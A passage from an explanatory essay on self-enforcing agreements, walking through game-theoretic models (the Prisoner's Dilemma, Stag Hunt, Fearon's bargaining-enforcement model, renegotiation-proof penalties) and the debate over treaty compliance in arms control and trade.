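# Self-Enforcing Agreements: How Enforcement Shapes Bargaining, and What Arms Control Contributes

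## Agreements without an outside enforcer

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep, given what it expects the others to do, without an outside enforcer. A shopkeeper and a regular customer have one when the shopkeeper gives fair weight because the customer would otherwise go elsewhere. Economists and game theorists developed the idea for dealings like this, and scholars of international relations adopted it because states are nearly always in the same position. If a rival breaks a treaty, a government can protest, retaliate or withdraw, but no court can make the rival comply, as a court could with a business contract. States still reach agreements, including arms agreements with their enemies, and some of these agreements last.

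Suppose two rival states can each build a new missile. If both build it, both pay for it and face a new threat, and neither gains an advantage. Both would be better off if neither built it, so they agree not to. But a state that secretly built the missile would gain an advantage over the one that kept its word, and the injured state would have no judge to turn to. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the US President's Science Advisory Committee, had seen an arms race with no such agreement. In his foreword to *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, he recalled that the Soviet Union had matched each American advance, leaving both countries with more destructive weapons and no defence against them.

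### Telser's test

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), the economist Lester Telser stated that a party to such an agreement stops cooperating if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Present value is what a series of future gains is worth today, with each gain discounted for the delay. Telser applied this rule to commerce, examining which sequences of prices keep a buyer and a seller dealing with each other, and when a group of sellers earns more by competing than by colluding.

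In the book chapter *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (1987), Telser describes agreements in which the parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred. No third party estimates the damage or decides whether the breach was deliberate or accidental, and the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement. The penalty for cheating is therefore the loss of the agreement. If continuing is worth 10 to a party and a violation is worth 12, the party violates. States can retaliate in more ways than Telser's buyers and sellers can, such as by imposing sanctions or building the forbidden weapon themselves, but they will do so only if they find it worthwhile.

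A binding contract works differently because a court can enforce it. Morrison points out in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements* that under domestic law, a party can break a contract if it can pay the damages. But a state that breaches an international agreement is unlikely to be forced to pay. A treaty may be legally binding and still depend in practice on each signatory's wish to keep it.

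In a self-enforcing agreement, each side's restraint is conditional on the other's. A mere declaration lacks this condition. A government that announces it will never deploy a certain weapon, whatever anyone else does, gives its rivals no reason to hold back, because they keep the benefit of its restraint even if they deploy the weapon themselves.

An imposed deal is also not self-enforcing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives several examples of victors limiting the arms of the defeated: Sparta destroyed Athens's walls and navy, Rome disarmed Carthage, and the Treaty of Versailles restricted German military power after the First World War. A strong outside power can likewise force terms on two weaker neighbours. Such terms last as long as the stronger party is able and willing to enforce them. The weaker parties may gain nothing from them except avoiding punishment.

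A self-enforcing agreement does not need a document. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found modern arms-control theory, discussed the moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing. Nobody had negotiated its details or signed anything, and neither side had a right to inspect the other. Schelling thought both sides had probably kept to it, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. Each was giving up improvements to its own weapons while the other did the same, and each would probably resume testing if the other did. He called this expectation "the main sanction of an arms-control agreement", signed or unsigned. He acknowledged that the arrangement was tentative and conditional, but wrote that any arms-control agreement might be too. The moratorium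 ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its simplest games describe most of the trouble that the missile-building states are in. The better known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. Two prisoners face a serious charge that the authorities cannot prove without a confession. If both keep silent, they each get a light sentence. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both confess, they each get a moderate one.

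The table below shows the prisoner's dilemma with missiles in place of confessions. Each cell gives State A's payoff, then State B's, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits, A gets 3 by limiting and 5 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by limiting and 1 by building. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both build and get 1, although both would have got 3 by limiting. Promising beforehand to limit doesn't change this, since each state would still gain by breaking its promise.

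The Stag Hunt is named after a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters surrounds a stag, and if they all stay at their posts, they all eat well. If any of them leaves to chase a passing rabbit, he eats lightly, the stag escapes, and the hunters who stayed get nothing.

| Stag Hunt | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here neither state is tempted to cheat a partner it trusts, because limiting brings 4 and building brings only 3. Each may still build out of fear that the other will. With these numbers, A does better by limiting only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to limit. (If that chance is *p*, limiting brings A an average of 4*p*, while building brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and the two are equal at *p* = 2/3.) A modest doubt about the other side is therefore enough to start an arms race that neither wants.

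A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. The first table has one equilibrium, in which both states build. The second has two in which each state makes a definite choice: both limit, or both build. If two states agree on an equilibrium and each expects the other to comply, neither can gain by breaking the agreement. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), writing about agreements between firms and employees, credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with recognizing in 1974 that equilibrium points can serve as self-enforcing agreements. Aumann later argued that an equilibrium may still fail to enforce itself.

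The game two states are playing can change. If the payoff for joint restraint in the first table rises from 3 to 6, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, because each state now does better under joint restraint than by cheating successfully. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), treats such changes as something governments can make deliberately. For example, a state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones reduces both its potential gain from a surprise attack and the threat to its rival.

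Some conflicts fit neither table. If both governments prefer an arms race to a mutual limit, they are in what game theorists call Deadlock, and there is no agreement to enforce. Oye relays Harrison Wagner's warning that an analyst who observes conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest. This is good advice for every argument about self-enforcement, because all of them assume there is a deal that both sides would prefer to none.

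### Repeated play and the discount rate

Unlike the prisoners, who meet once, states usually deal with each other repeatedly. In a repeated game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind is Tit-for-Tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

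Suppose the two states play the Prisoner's Dilemma once a year, and B follows Tit-for-Tat. If A builds every year, it gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, because B then builds too. If A keeps to the limit, it gets 3 every year. Over five years, A gets 9 by building and 15 by keeping to the limit. Over two years the totals are equal, and over a single year A gets more by building, 5 rather than 3.

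These sums treat a gain in the fifth year as worth the same as a gain today, which few governments would accept. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less a party values a gain for each year it must wait. At a rate of 10%, a gain of 110 next year is worth 100 now. When A cheats, it gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). If the game has no foreseeable end, those losses have a present value of 20 at a discount rate of 10%, far more than the gain of 2. At a rate of 200%, which would suit a government that doubts it will survive the year, the losses are worth only 1, so A cheats. Political scientists call the influence of expected future dealings on present choices the shadow of the future, and the shadow is long when the discount rate is low. Oye's example of a short shadow is a leader in a final term, who is likely to discount the future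 more heavily than one running for re-election.

Repetition can make restraint an equilibrium even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not guarantee restraint, because both states building every year is also an equilibrium. Oye reports that in laboratory experiments, cooperation rises substantially when the same players meet repeatedly. One objection is that if everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, or therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye answers that governments generally do not know when their last dealing will come, which seems right for most of diplomacy.

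A more serious limit is that the game has to stay the same from one round to the next. Yearly military budgets come close to meeting this condition, because a state that finds its rival has overspent this year will have roughly the same options for responding next year. A surprise attack can violate the condition by destroying the victim's ability to retaliate. When one violation could decide the contest, the states are playing something close to a single-round game, and the threat of later retaliation deters much less.

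To retaliate, each side must also be able to tell what the other has done. This is clear in the stories about prisoners and hunters, where nobody can mistake a confession or an abandoned post, but it is less clear between governments. In Oye's example, the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas in the 1970s of what would breach their détente. A government may also fail to detect a violation of an arms agreement. Even if it detects one, it may be slow to respond in kind, or to stop responding once the other side complies again, because arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon they have begun.

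### What arms control means

Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) defines arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to avoid a war that neither wants, to keep down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of a war if one comes. This is broader than disarmament, which is what many people take the term to mean. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls it the most widely used definition. Both sides share these aims, and arms control in this sense rests on the recognition that their military relations involve "strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict.

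This definition does not require fewer weapons. Schelling argued that rivals might sensibly negotiate for more arms, fewer arms, different arms, or arrangements added to the arms they already had. Two states that both fear a surprise attack could let each other build observation posts on their soil. Both might welcome missile submarines that were hard to destroy, since their owner would be under no pressure to fire first. Such measures could cost more than the forces they replaced. The definition also covers restraint without a formal text, such as the test moratorium. The moratorium would fit less easily under a narrower definition that Krepon quotes from Robert Bowie, a contributor to the same debate, who applied the term to "any agreement among several powers" to regulate their military capability.

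Cooperation of this kind does not require trust. Schelling thought pretending to trust each other could even get in the way, because the parties have to see clearly why each of them would comply. He pointed to ancient despots who hated one another but kept the peace by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass.

The definition requires a common interest, and critics have questioned this requirement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* stresses that states often enter arms negotiations to gain an edge. Between the world wars, for instance, the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Robert Jervis defends the claim that hostile states almost always share important military interests, and calls it the fundamental postulate of arms control. But he concedes that where one side is highly aggressive,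 good military policy and good arms control will often diverge. The common interest may then be narrow, though he thinks it rarely disappears between nuclear powers, because both need to avoid all-out war.

The enforceable terms between two rivals are those that both would rather keep than break. Any others will fail, however carefully diplomats draft them. Arms control cannot provide an outside enforcer, but it can change how much a party would gain by cheating and how soon the other side would find out. The remaining questions are which terms can survive without an enforcer and how arms control can enlarge that set.

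## Which terms the parties can enforce themselves

Two rivals could agree to limit their missiles in many ways. They might allow each side a thousand, or one side twice as many as the other, and each version would divide the benefits differently. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, worked out which versions two states would keep without an outside enforcer. In his model, the states first bargain over the terms and then live under them in what he calls the enforcement phase. They look ahead to that phase as they bargain, so they have no reason to argue seriously over a deal that would later collapse.

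### The condition for keeping a deal

Suppose cooperation brings the two states a combined benefit of 1 per year. A deal is a number *z* between 0 and 1. State 1 gets *z* per year and state 2 gets 1 − *z*. At *z* = 0.5 they share equally, and at *z* = 0.8 state 1 gets four times as much as state 2.

If one state cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets *a* > 1 per year and the other state suffers a loss. If neither cooperates, state 1 loses *c*₁ per year and state 2 loses *c*₂, which are their costs of non-agreement. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one with missiles, but the reward for joint restraint now depends on the terms.

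A cheater collects *a* only until the other state's response takes effect. This delay is the response lag, Δ. (Fearon calls it a detection lag, but he includes the time needed to respond.) If Δ were zero, cheating would gain nothing and every deal would be self-enforcing.

Fearon uses a very severe penalty that game theorists call a grim trigger. Once either state observes any cheating, both stop cooperating and never resume.

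State 1 now compares two streams of payoffs. Fearon discounts continuously, so a gain of 1 that arrives after *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) today, where e is about 2.718. If *r* is 10% a year, a gain of 1 three years away is worth about 0.74 today.

If state 1 complies, it gets *z* every year forever, which has a present value of *z*/*r*. At a rate of 10%, for example, an equal share is worth 0.5/0.1, or 5.

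If state 1 cheats, it gets *a* per year during the lag. A stream of *a* that never ended would be worth *a*/*r*, and the part of it that falls after the lag would be worth *a*e^(−*r*Δ)/*r*, so the part that state 1 actually collects is worth *a*(1 − e^(−*r*Δ))/*r*. After the lag it loses *c*₁ per year for good, which costs it *c*₁e^(−*r*Δ)/*r* in present value. State 1 therefore complies if

*z*/*r* ≥ [*a*(1 − e^(−*r*Δ)) − *c*₁e^(−*r*Δ)]/*r*

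Multiplying both sides by *r* and collecting terms gives

*z* ≥ *a* − (*a* + *c*₁)e^(−*r*Δ)

The same steps for state 2 give

1 − *z* ≥ *a* − (*a* + *c*₂)e^(−*r*Δ)

The right-hand side of each condition is the smallest share for which that state will comply. A deal is self-enforcing if both conditions hold. Neither condition includes the victim's loss, because a state deciding whether to cheat weighs only its own gain against its own later losses.

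### How a slow response narrows the choice

The table below works through an invented case in which *a* = 2, both costs of non-agreement are 0.5, and the discount rate is 10% a year.

| Response lag | Smallest share a state will honour | Enforceable values of *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 years | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 years | 0.148 | 0.148 to 0.852 |
| 4 years | 0.324 | 0.324 to 0.676 |
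| 5 years | 0.484 | 0.484 to 0.516 |
| More than about 5.1 years | more than 0.5 | none |

With a lag of one or two years, the states could enforce any division, even one that gave a state nothing, because that state would still avoid its cost of non-agreement. Beyond about 2.2 years, they could no longer enforce the most unequal divisions. By five years they could enforce only a nearly equal split, and beyond about 5.1 years they could enforce none, because each state would need more than half of the benefit to comply.

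For a state with a share of 0.3, complying is worth 3. If the lag is three years, cheating is worth only about 1.5, so the state complies. If the lag is four years, cheating is worth about 3.2, so it cheats. A state with a share of 0.5 would still comply with a four-year lag, because the same cheating would put at risk a stream worth 5.

Poor monitoring therefore removes lopsided deals first. The state with the smaller share has less to lose when cooperation ends, so a longer lag tempts it sooner. This is an awkward result for a government that drives a hard bargain. If it pushes its rival's share below the minimum, it wins terms that the rival won't keep. (Where the costs of non-agreement differ, so do the two minimum shares, and the last deal to survive is no longer an equal split.)

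The discount rate and the lag enter the condition only through their product, *r*Δ, so halving the response lag helps enforcement as much as halving both states' discount rate would. At a discount rate of 5%, no deal is enforceable once the lag reaches 10.2 years, compared with 5.1 years at 10%. Governments can often improve monitoring but can do little about each other's patience, which may explain why arms negotiators spend so much time on monitoring.

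The gain from cheating and the costs of non-agreement also affect which divisions the states can enforce. If the gain from cheating rises from 2 to 3, the states can enforce only divisions from 0.407 to 0.593 with a three-year lag. If both costs of non-agreement double to 1, they can enforce every division even with a four-year lag.

None of these figures describes a real treaty. Fearon also assumes that the victim always discovers the violation once the lag has passed, that the gain from cheating is the same whatever the terms, and that a cheater can't use the lag to win outright.

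### Penalties that end

Few governments would abandon a useful treaty forever over one violation, as the grim trigger requires. Fearon says he chose it for convenience and that no substantive result depends critically on it, provided the states don't make the penalty depend on how the bargaining went. Under a temporary penalty, the effects do keep the same direction, but fewer deals are enforceable.

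Suppose both states stop cooperating for a fixed number of years after a violation and then return to the original terms. Shortening this penalty, like slowing the response, rules out the most unequal deals first. In the invented case, with a lag of one year, a penalty of about 1.7 years is enough to sustain an equal split, but a state with a share of only 0.1 must face about four years to keep complying. With a lag of three years, a permanent penalty sustains shares from 0.148 to 0.852, a ten-year penalty sustains only those from 0.391 to 0.609, and a five-year penalty sustains none.

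According to the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a penalty must make the violator lose at least as much as it could gain from the violation. They point out that two standards that sound fairer, matching the size of the violation and matching the harm to the victim, may each produce a response too small to deter. A state that secretly builds fifty forbidden missiles and sees its rival openly build fifty may still gain overall if it had the use of its own missiles for several years before the rival began.

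### Why the parties may renegotiate instead

Another weakness of a permanent penalty is that it also hurts the injured state. In the invented case with an equal split, each state gets 0.5 a year while they cooperate and loses 0.5 a year while they don't. After a violation, the cheater could propose that they forget it and resume cooperating. Each would gain 1 a year, so the injured state would be tempted to agree. But if both states expect this to happen, the threat of permanent punishment won't deter either of them from cheating.

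Farrell and Maskin built a theory around this objection in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). They find it inconsistent to suppose that players who believe cooperation can last would give it up for good because one of them once cheated. The standard test of a threat misses this problem because it checks only one player at a time. If my rival has stopped cooperating for good, I gain nothing by resuming alone, so I keep punishing. But two players who can talk to each other can agree to stop the punishment. A review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) shows how odd the usual reasoning is, since the injured player punishes only because the original cheater would otherwise punish it for failing to do so.

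Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it passes the standard test and never leads to a situation that is worse for both players than another situation the same plan could lead to. Under such a plan, the players never have a shared reason to skip the punishment. The grim trigger is not weakly renegotiation-proof, because permanent mutual punishment is worse for both players than the cooperation it replaces.

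A better penalty makes the injured player want to carry it out. In Farrell and Maskin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. After a violation, the cheater must cooperate for a time while the injured player defects. The injured player then gets 3 a round instead of the usual 2, so it has no reason to forgive early. The cheater accepts −1 a round because refusing would restart the penalty.

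With these payoffs, one round of penance can be enough. A player who cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, getting −1 instead of 2. A player who refuses the penance gains and loses the same amounts. A player who values the next round at least a third as much as the present one will therefore do neither. Farrell and Maskin show that sufficiently patient players can use penalties of this kind to support any feasible outcome that both prefer to mutual defection.

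The equivalent in an arms treaty would be for the violator to return to the limit while the injured state temporarily exceeded it. This would avoid the waste of ending the treaty permanently, but the violator would have to be militarily weaker for a time, just when its rival has a new grievance. A violator that feared attack might refuse, and a payment or a trade concession might then work better.

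In some other games, renegotiation does shrink the range of workable deals. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that collude to share a monopoly profit. If the firms could not renegotiate, patient firms could sustain any split that left each with something. When they can, each firm needs more than a ninth of the profit if they compete by choosing quantities, and almost a third if they compete on price. This is because a workable penalty must hold the cheater below its normal share while giving the other firm at least its normal share. If the other firm already takes nearly everything, no penalty can give it that much. Here too the lopsided deals fail first, even though detecting cheating is not the problem. Farrell and Maskin also construct a variant of stone-scissors-paper in which no cooperation survives renegotiation.

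Such total failures are rare. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost every two-player game, patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof plan that wastes nothing. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found an incorrect step in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions.

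A more serious complaint is that the weak test is too easy to pass. As *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* notes, a plan that repeats an equilibrium of the single-round game forever passes it. If two states plan to build missiles every year whatever happens, their plan passes because it contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger test also rules out any plan that can lead to a situation worse for both players than some other plan that passes the weak test. In some games, though, no plan passes the stronger test.

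The result about penance is the useful one for treaties. Renegotiation undermines a threat that hurts both sides equally, but not one that the injured side would be glad to carry out.

### Calculated cheating and honest failure

All of these models treat a violation as a calculated act, but the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that most violations are. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can verify this, since there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the opposite assumption, that states break treaties whenever it benefits them, can't be verified either.

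They have several reasons for preferring their own assumption. Governments have little time for decisions and don't recalculate the value of every treaty every week. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it as they follow other rules, and any official who favours open violation has a lot of persuading to do. Governments also spend years shaping treaties to suit their interests, so frequent violation probably means the original bargain was bad.

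Breaking a promise also has consequences that the same act would not have without the promise. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. They argue that a new Soviet missile defence would have prompted some limited American countermeasure if there had been no treaty, but would have endangered cooperation between the two countries on every subject if it breached the treaty. Fearon's model can include this effect as a higher cost of non-agreement. A sense of legal obligation, which Chayes and Chayes consider a motive in its own right, is harder to fit into the model.

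According to Downs and colleagues, Chayes and Chayes think states mostly mean to comply, and blame violations on ambiguous treaty language, governments' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and social or economic changes beyond governments' control. They would respond with consultation, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They regard sanctions as expensive, hard to organize and of doubtful effect, and ask only that overall compliance stay at a level the parties find acceptable. Downs and colleagues call this the managerial school because it treats non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish.

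The managerial school shows that the grim trigger is dangerous when a violation was a mistake, because permanent punishment then destroys a good agreement and deters nothing. The more often parties violate terms unintentionally, the stronger the case for investigating before retaliating, even though investigating delays the response.

### Do states agree only to what they can enforce?

Downs and colleagues don't dispute that compliance is generally high. Simmons observes that even some leading realists, who expect states to follow power and interest, would grant that it is fairly widespread. The managerial school infers from high compliance that enforcement matters little, but Downs and colleagues reply that states may be choosing treaties that need little enforcement.

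They illustrate the error with a member of a school board who wants to know whether cuts in music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. To learn anything from the number of mistakes, she would have to account for the difficulty of the music.

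For treaties, difficulty corresponds to what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that bans a weapon nobody plans to build is shallow, and even perfect compliance with it is not evidence about enforcement. Depth differs from Fearon's *z*, which describes how a deal divides the benefits. A deeper treaty can be more valuable to both parties and still be harder to enforce, because it also increases the gain from cheating.

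In their own tariff model, two countries would each charge 100% without a treaty, and they discount the future at about 5% per period. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut needs a threatened penalty of only two periods, but even a permanent penalty could support a cut of no more than about 37%.

The arms agreements of the 1970s fit this argument well. The interim agreement of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels. The United States had none under construction, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The agreement also let both sides add submarine-launched missiles and did little to stop them from improving the weapons they had. Its successor, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues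 calculate that it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

Later agreements fit the argument less well. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons in Europe, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and their warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that these treaties were deeper and had no enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have built without the treaties. They may be right, but the argument then depends heavily on guesses about what states would otherwise have done. An analyst who can call any well-kept treaty shallow after the fact can't be proved wrong, and Downs and colleagues describe their own estimates of depth as crude.

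Downs and colleagues' evidence from trade is stronger, because it follows one policy area as its rules tighten. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and the members authorized sanctions only once. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) reduced many trade barriers further and strengthened the penalties at the same time. A ruling now took effect unless every member voted to reject it, and the winning party automatically gained the right to retaliate if the offender neither stopped nor paid compensation. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger penalties. But greater political will could have produced both changes, so the timing alone does not show that one depended on the other.

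Both schools cite oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but ships discharged from three to over thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 the governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that ships would not fill their oil tanks with seawater and pump it out again. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. The managerial school credits openness, since an inspector in port can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, since a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Fearon's condition suggests that both explanations are needed, because the new rule shortened the response lag and the power to detain ships ensured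 a response.

Discovery cuts a cheater's gains short only if someone acts on it, though the action can be as simple as ending one's own restraint. A victim that sees the violation and does nothing has an infinite response lag, however good its monitoring. This is also a reply to the managerial school's claim that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions.

Downs and colleagues give clear examples of deliberate cheating. After the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, as did an Italian cruiser. Vague wording can't explain ships that were heavier than their owners said. The battleship *Yamato*, which Downs and colleagues also cite, is a poor example because Japan began building it in 1937,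 after leaving the treaty. The other cases refute the idea that deliberate cheating hardly matters, but they don't show that it is the usual kind of violation. Downs and colleagues say they chose their cases as counterexamples, not as typical violations.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Chayes and Chayes accept the main claim of Downs and colleagues, that states may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and may settle for a looser agreement. But Chayes and Chayes are more hopeful, because they think a loose agreement can lead to a serious one.

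Fearon agrees that the treaties we can observe are a biased sample. If governments expect every possible deal to fail, they may negotiate for show, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. Studies of serious negotiations will then find little fear of cheating, as one study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit did, because governments have already avoided the cases where that fear was greatest. He proposes looking at a whole policy area over time and asking whether leaders believed the enforcement problem was keeping them from valuable agreements. If it was, they should have been unhappy and looking for remedies.

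Fearon applies this test to American and Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s and gets a mixed answer. The two governments spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, because each could easily tell if the other resumed testing in the atmosphere. This is what Downs and colleagues would predict. But in the 1950s most senior American officials thought an arms build-up would serve the country better than deeper cuts, so they were not looking for a way to enforce such cuts. Some expected the Soviet economy to give way first. Fearon concludes that the larger obstacle was disagreement over the terms on which the arms race would end, which better monitoring alone could not have resolved.

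## Why bargaining and enforcement affect each other

Fearon argues that the conditions that allow two states to enforce an agreement also give each a reason to delay it in the hope of better terms. Better monitoring in the 1950s might therefore have given the American and Soviet governments more reason to argue over terms.

His argument has four premises:

1. Rivals could write an agreement in many ways, and several of these versions would leave both better off than no agreement.
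2. The rivals rank those versions differently.
3. They have reason to bargain seriously only over versions that they expect each other to keep.
4. The longer an agreement will last, the more its terms are worth, and the longer it pays to hold out for good ones.

If all four are true, patience both helps and hinders cooperation, because patient states are less tempted to cheat but have more to gain from bargaining hard.

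The first premise fails in Deadlock, where both sides prefer an arms race to any limit. The premise that durable terms are worth a longer fight depends on how harmful the delay is, and it needs a model to support it.

The tables for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt each contain only one cooperative outcome, so they leave nothing to bargain over. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, had already argued that both games were inadequate in most cases for how scholars used them. Scholars had used them to argue that conflict often results from the lack of any authority above states, rather than from aggressive governments. Wagner called for better models of how states enforce agreements without such an authority, which he thought would help explain why they cooperate more easily in some areas than in others. He also showed that players can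 cooperate in a single game much like the Prisoner's Dilemma if it consists of an indefinite series of moves, because each can then respond to the other before the game ends. This helps only if the response comes quickly enough to matter, so the response lag is again a problem. Fearon adds a stage before enforcement, in which the states choose the agreement they will enforce.

### Holding out for the better deal

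Fearon reduces the choice to two deals, *x* and *y*. State 1 prefers *x* and state 2 prefers *y*. Each holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in, and each bears its cost of non-agreement while they wait. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

In the invented case from the previous section, cheating brings 2 a year, both costs of non-agreement are 0.5, and the response lag is three years. Suppose *x* gives state 1 a share of 0.8 and *y* gives it 0.2, so the two states are bargaining over 0.6 a year.

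At a discount rate of 20%, a state will honour a deal only if its share is at least 0.628, so *x*, *y* and an equal split would all fail. A state might as well refuse forever, or concede at once and then cheat. At 10%, the smallest share that a state will honour falls to 0.148, so both *x* and *y* are enforceable and the states have a reason to compete over which one they adopt. The two deals become enforceable when the rate falls to about 11%.

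How long the states fight depends on whether waiting a little longer is worthwhile. By conceding, state 1 would get 0.2 a year instead of losing 0.5, so waiting leaves it 0.7 a year worse off. But if state 2 gives in first, state 1 gains an extra 0.6 every year from then on, which at a discount rate of 10% has a present value of 0.6/0.1, or 6. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for state 1 if state 2 gives in at a rate above 0.7/6, or about 11.7% a year.

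In the equilibrium that Fearon studies, state 2 gives in at exactly this rate, so state 1 is indifferent between conceding and waiting. The same is true with the states reversed. Neither knows when the other will concede, but each knows the odds. Since either concession ends the contest, it ends at a combined rate of about 23.3% a year, and the average wait is 1/0.233, or 4.3 years. The general formula is

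expected delay = (*x* − *y*)/(*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

| Discount rate | Smallest share a state will honour | Present value of winning the better deal | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.628 | none, since neither deal would last | no serious bargaining |
| 10% | 0.148 | 6 | 4.3 years |
| 5% | 0 | 12 | 8.6 years |

Halving the discount rate from 10% to 5% doubles the value of winning, while the loss from a year of waiting stays at 0.7. Each state will therefore keep waiting even if its rival is only half as likely to give in, so the contest lasts twice as long. A patient state holds out longer because it values the better deal highly and doesn't much mind getting it a few years late.

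The delay also depends on how far apart the two deals are. If they gave state 1 shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected delay at a 10% discount rate would be only 1.1 years. Higher costs of non-agreement also shorten the contest. Doubling both costs to 1 reduces the original 4.3 years to 2.5. In one of Fearon's examples, the costs are five times the yearly stake, and at a 10% discount rate the states agree within a year about 63% of the time.

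In the invented case, this waiting wastes 60% of the value of the states' agreement. Each state is indifferent between holding out and conceding immediately, so on average it gets no more from the contest than the worse deal would have given it. That is 0.2 a year for each, or 0.4 out of the 1 that they could have shared. By their own valuation, the states lose the same proportion whether the discount rate is 5% or 10%, because at the lower rate the contest lasts longer but they care less about each year's delay. The extra years still matter if each brings some risk of war, because anyone who would be caught up in that war faces the risk for twice as long.

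### How better monitoring can prolong the argument

A slow response rules out lopsided deals first, so it also limits what the states can demand of each other. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and each state holds out for the best deal that its rival would still keep. With a response lag of five years, each holds out for a share of 0.516 rather than 0.484, and the formula gives an expected delay of two months before they agree. The expected delay rises to 2.1 years if the lag is four years, and to 5.4 years if the lag is three. With a lag of two years, every division is enforceable, so each state can demand everything, and the expected delay is ten years.

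These figures are exaggerated, since few governments demand the whole benefit. But they show how monitoring could make a bargain easier to enforce and harder to reach. The first strategic arms talks fit this pattern. Fearon reports that once satellites made it possible to count missile launchers, the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count and how many each side could have. He similarly concludes that states may find it harder to agree on an international institution's rules the stronger they expect the institution to be.

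This doesn't mean states should prefer poor monitoring, because the same two states couldn't enforce any agreement if they responded to violations too slowly. And a government that values a treaty mainly for the danger it removes may quickly accept an ordinary share of the benefits, even if it could have demanded much more.

### Why studying negotiations hides enforcement problems

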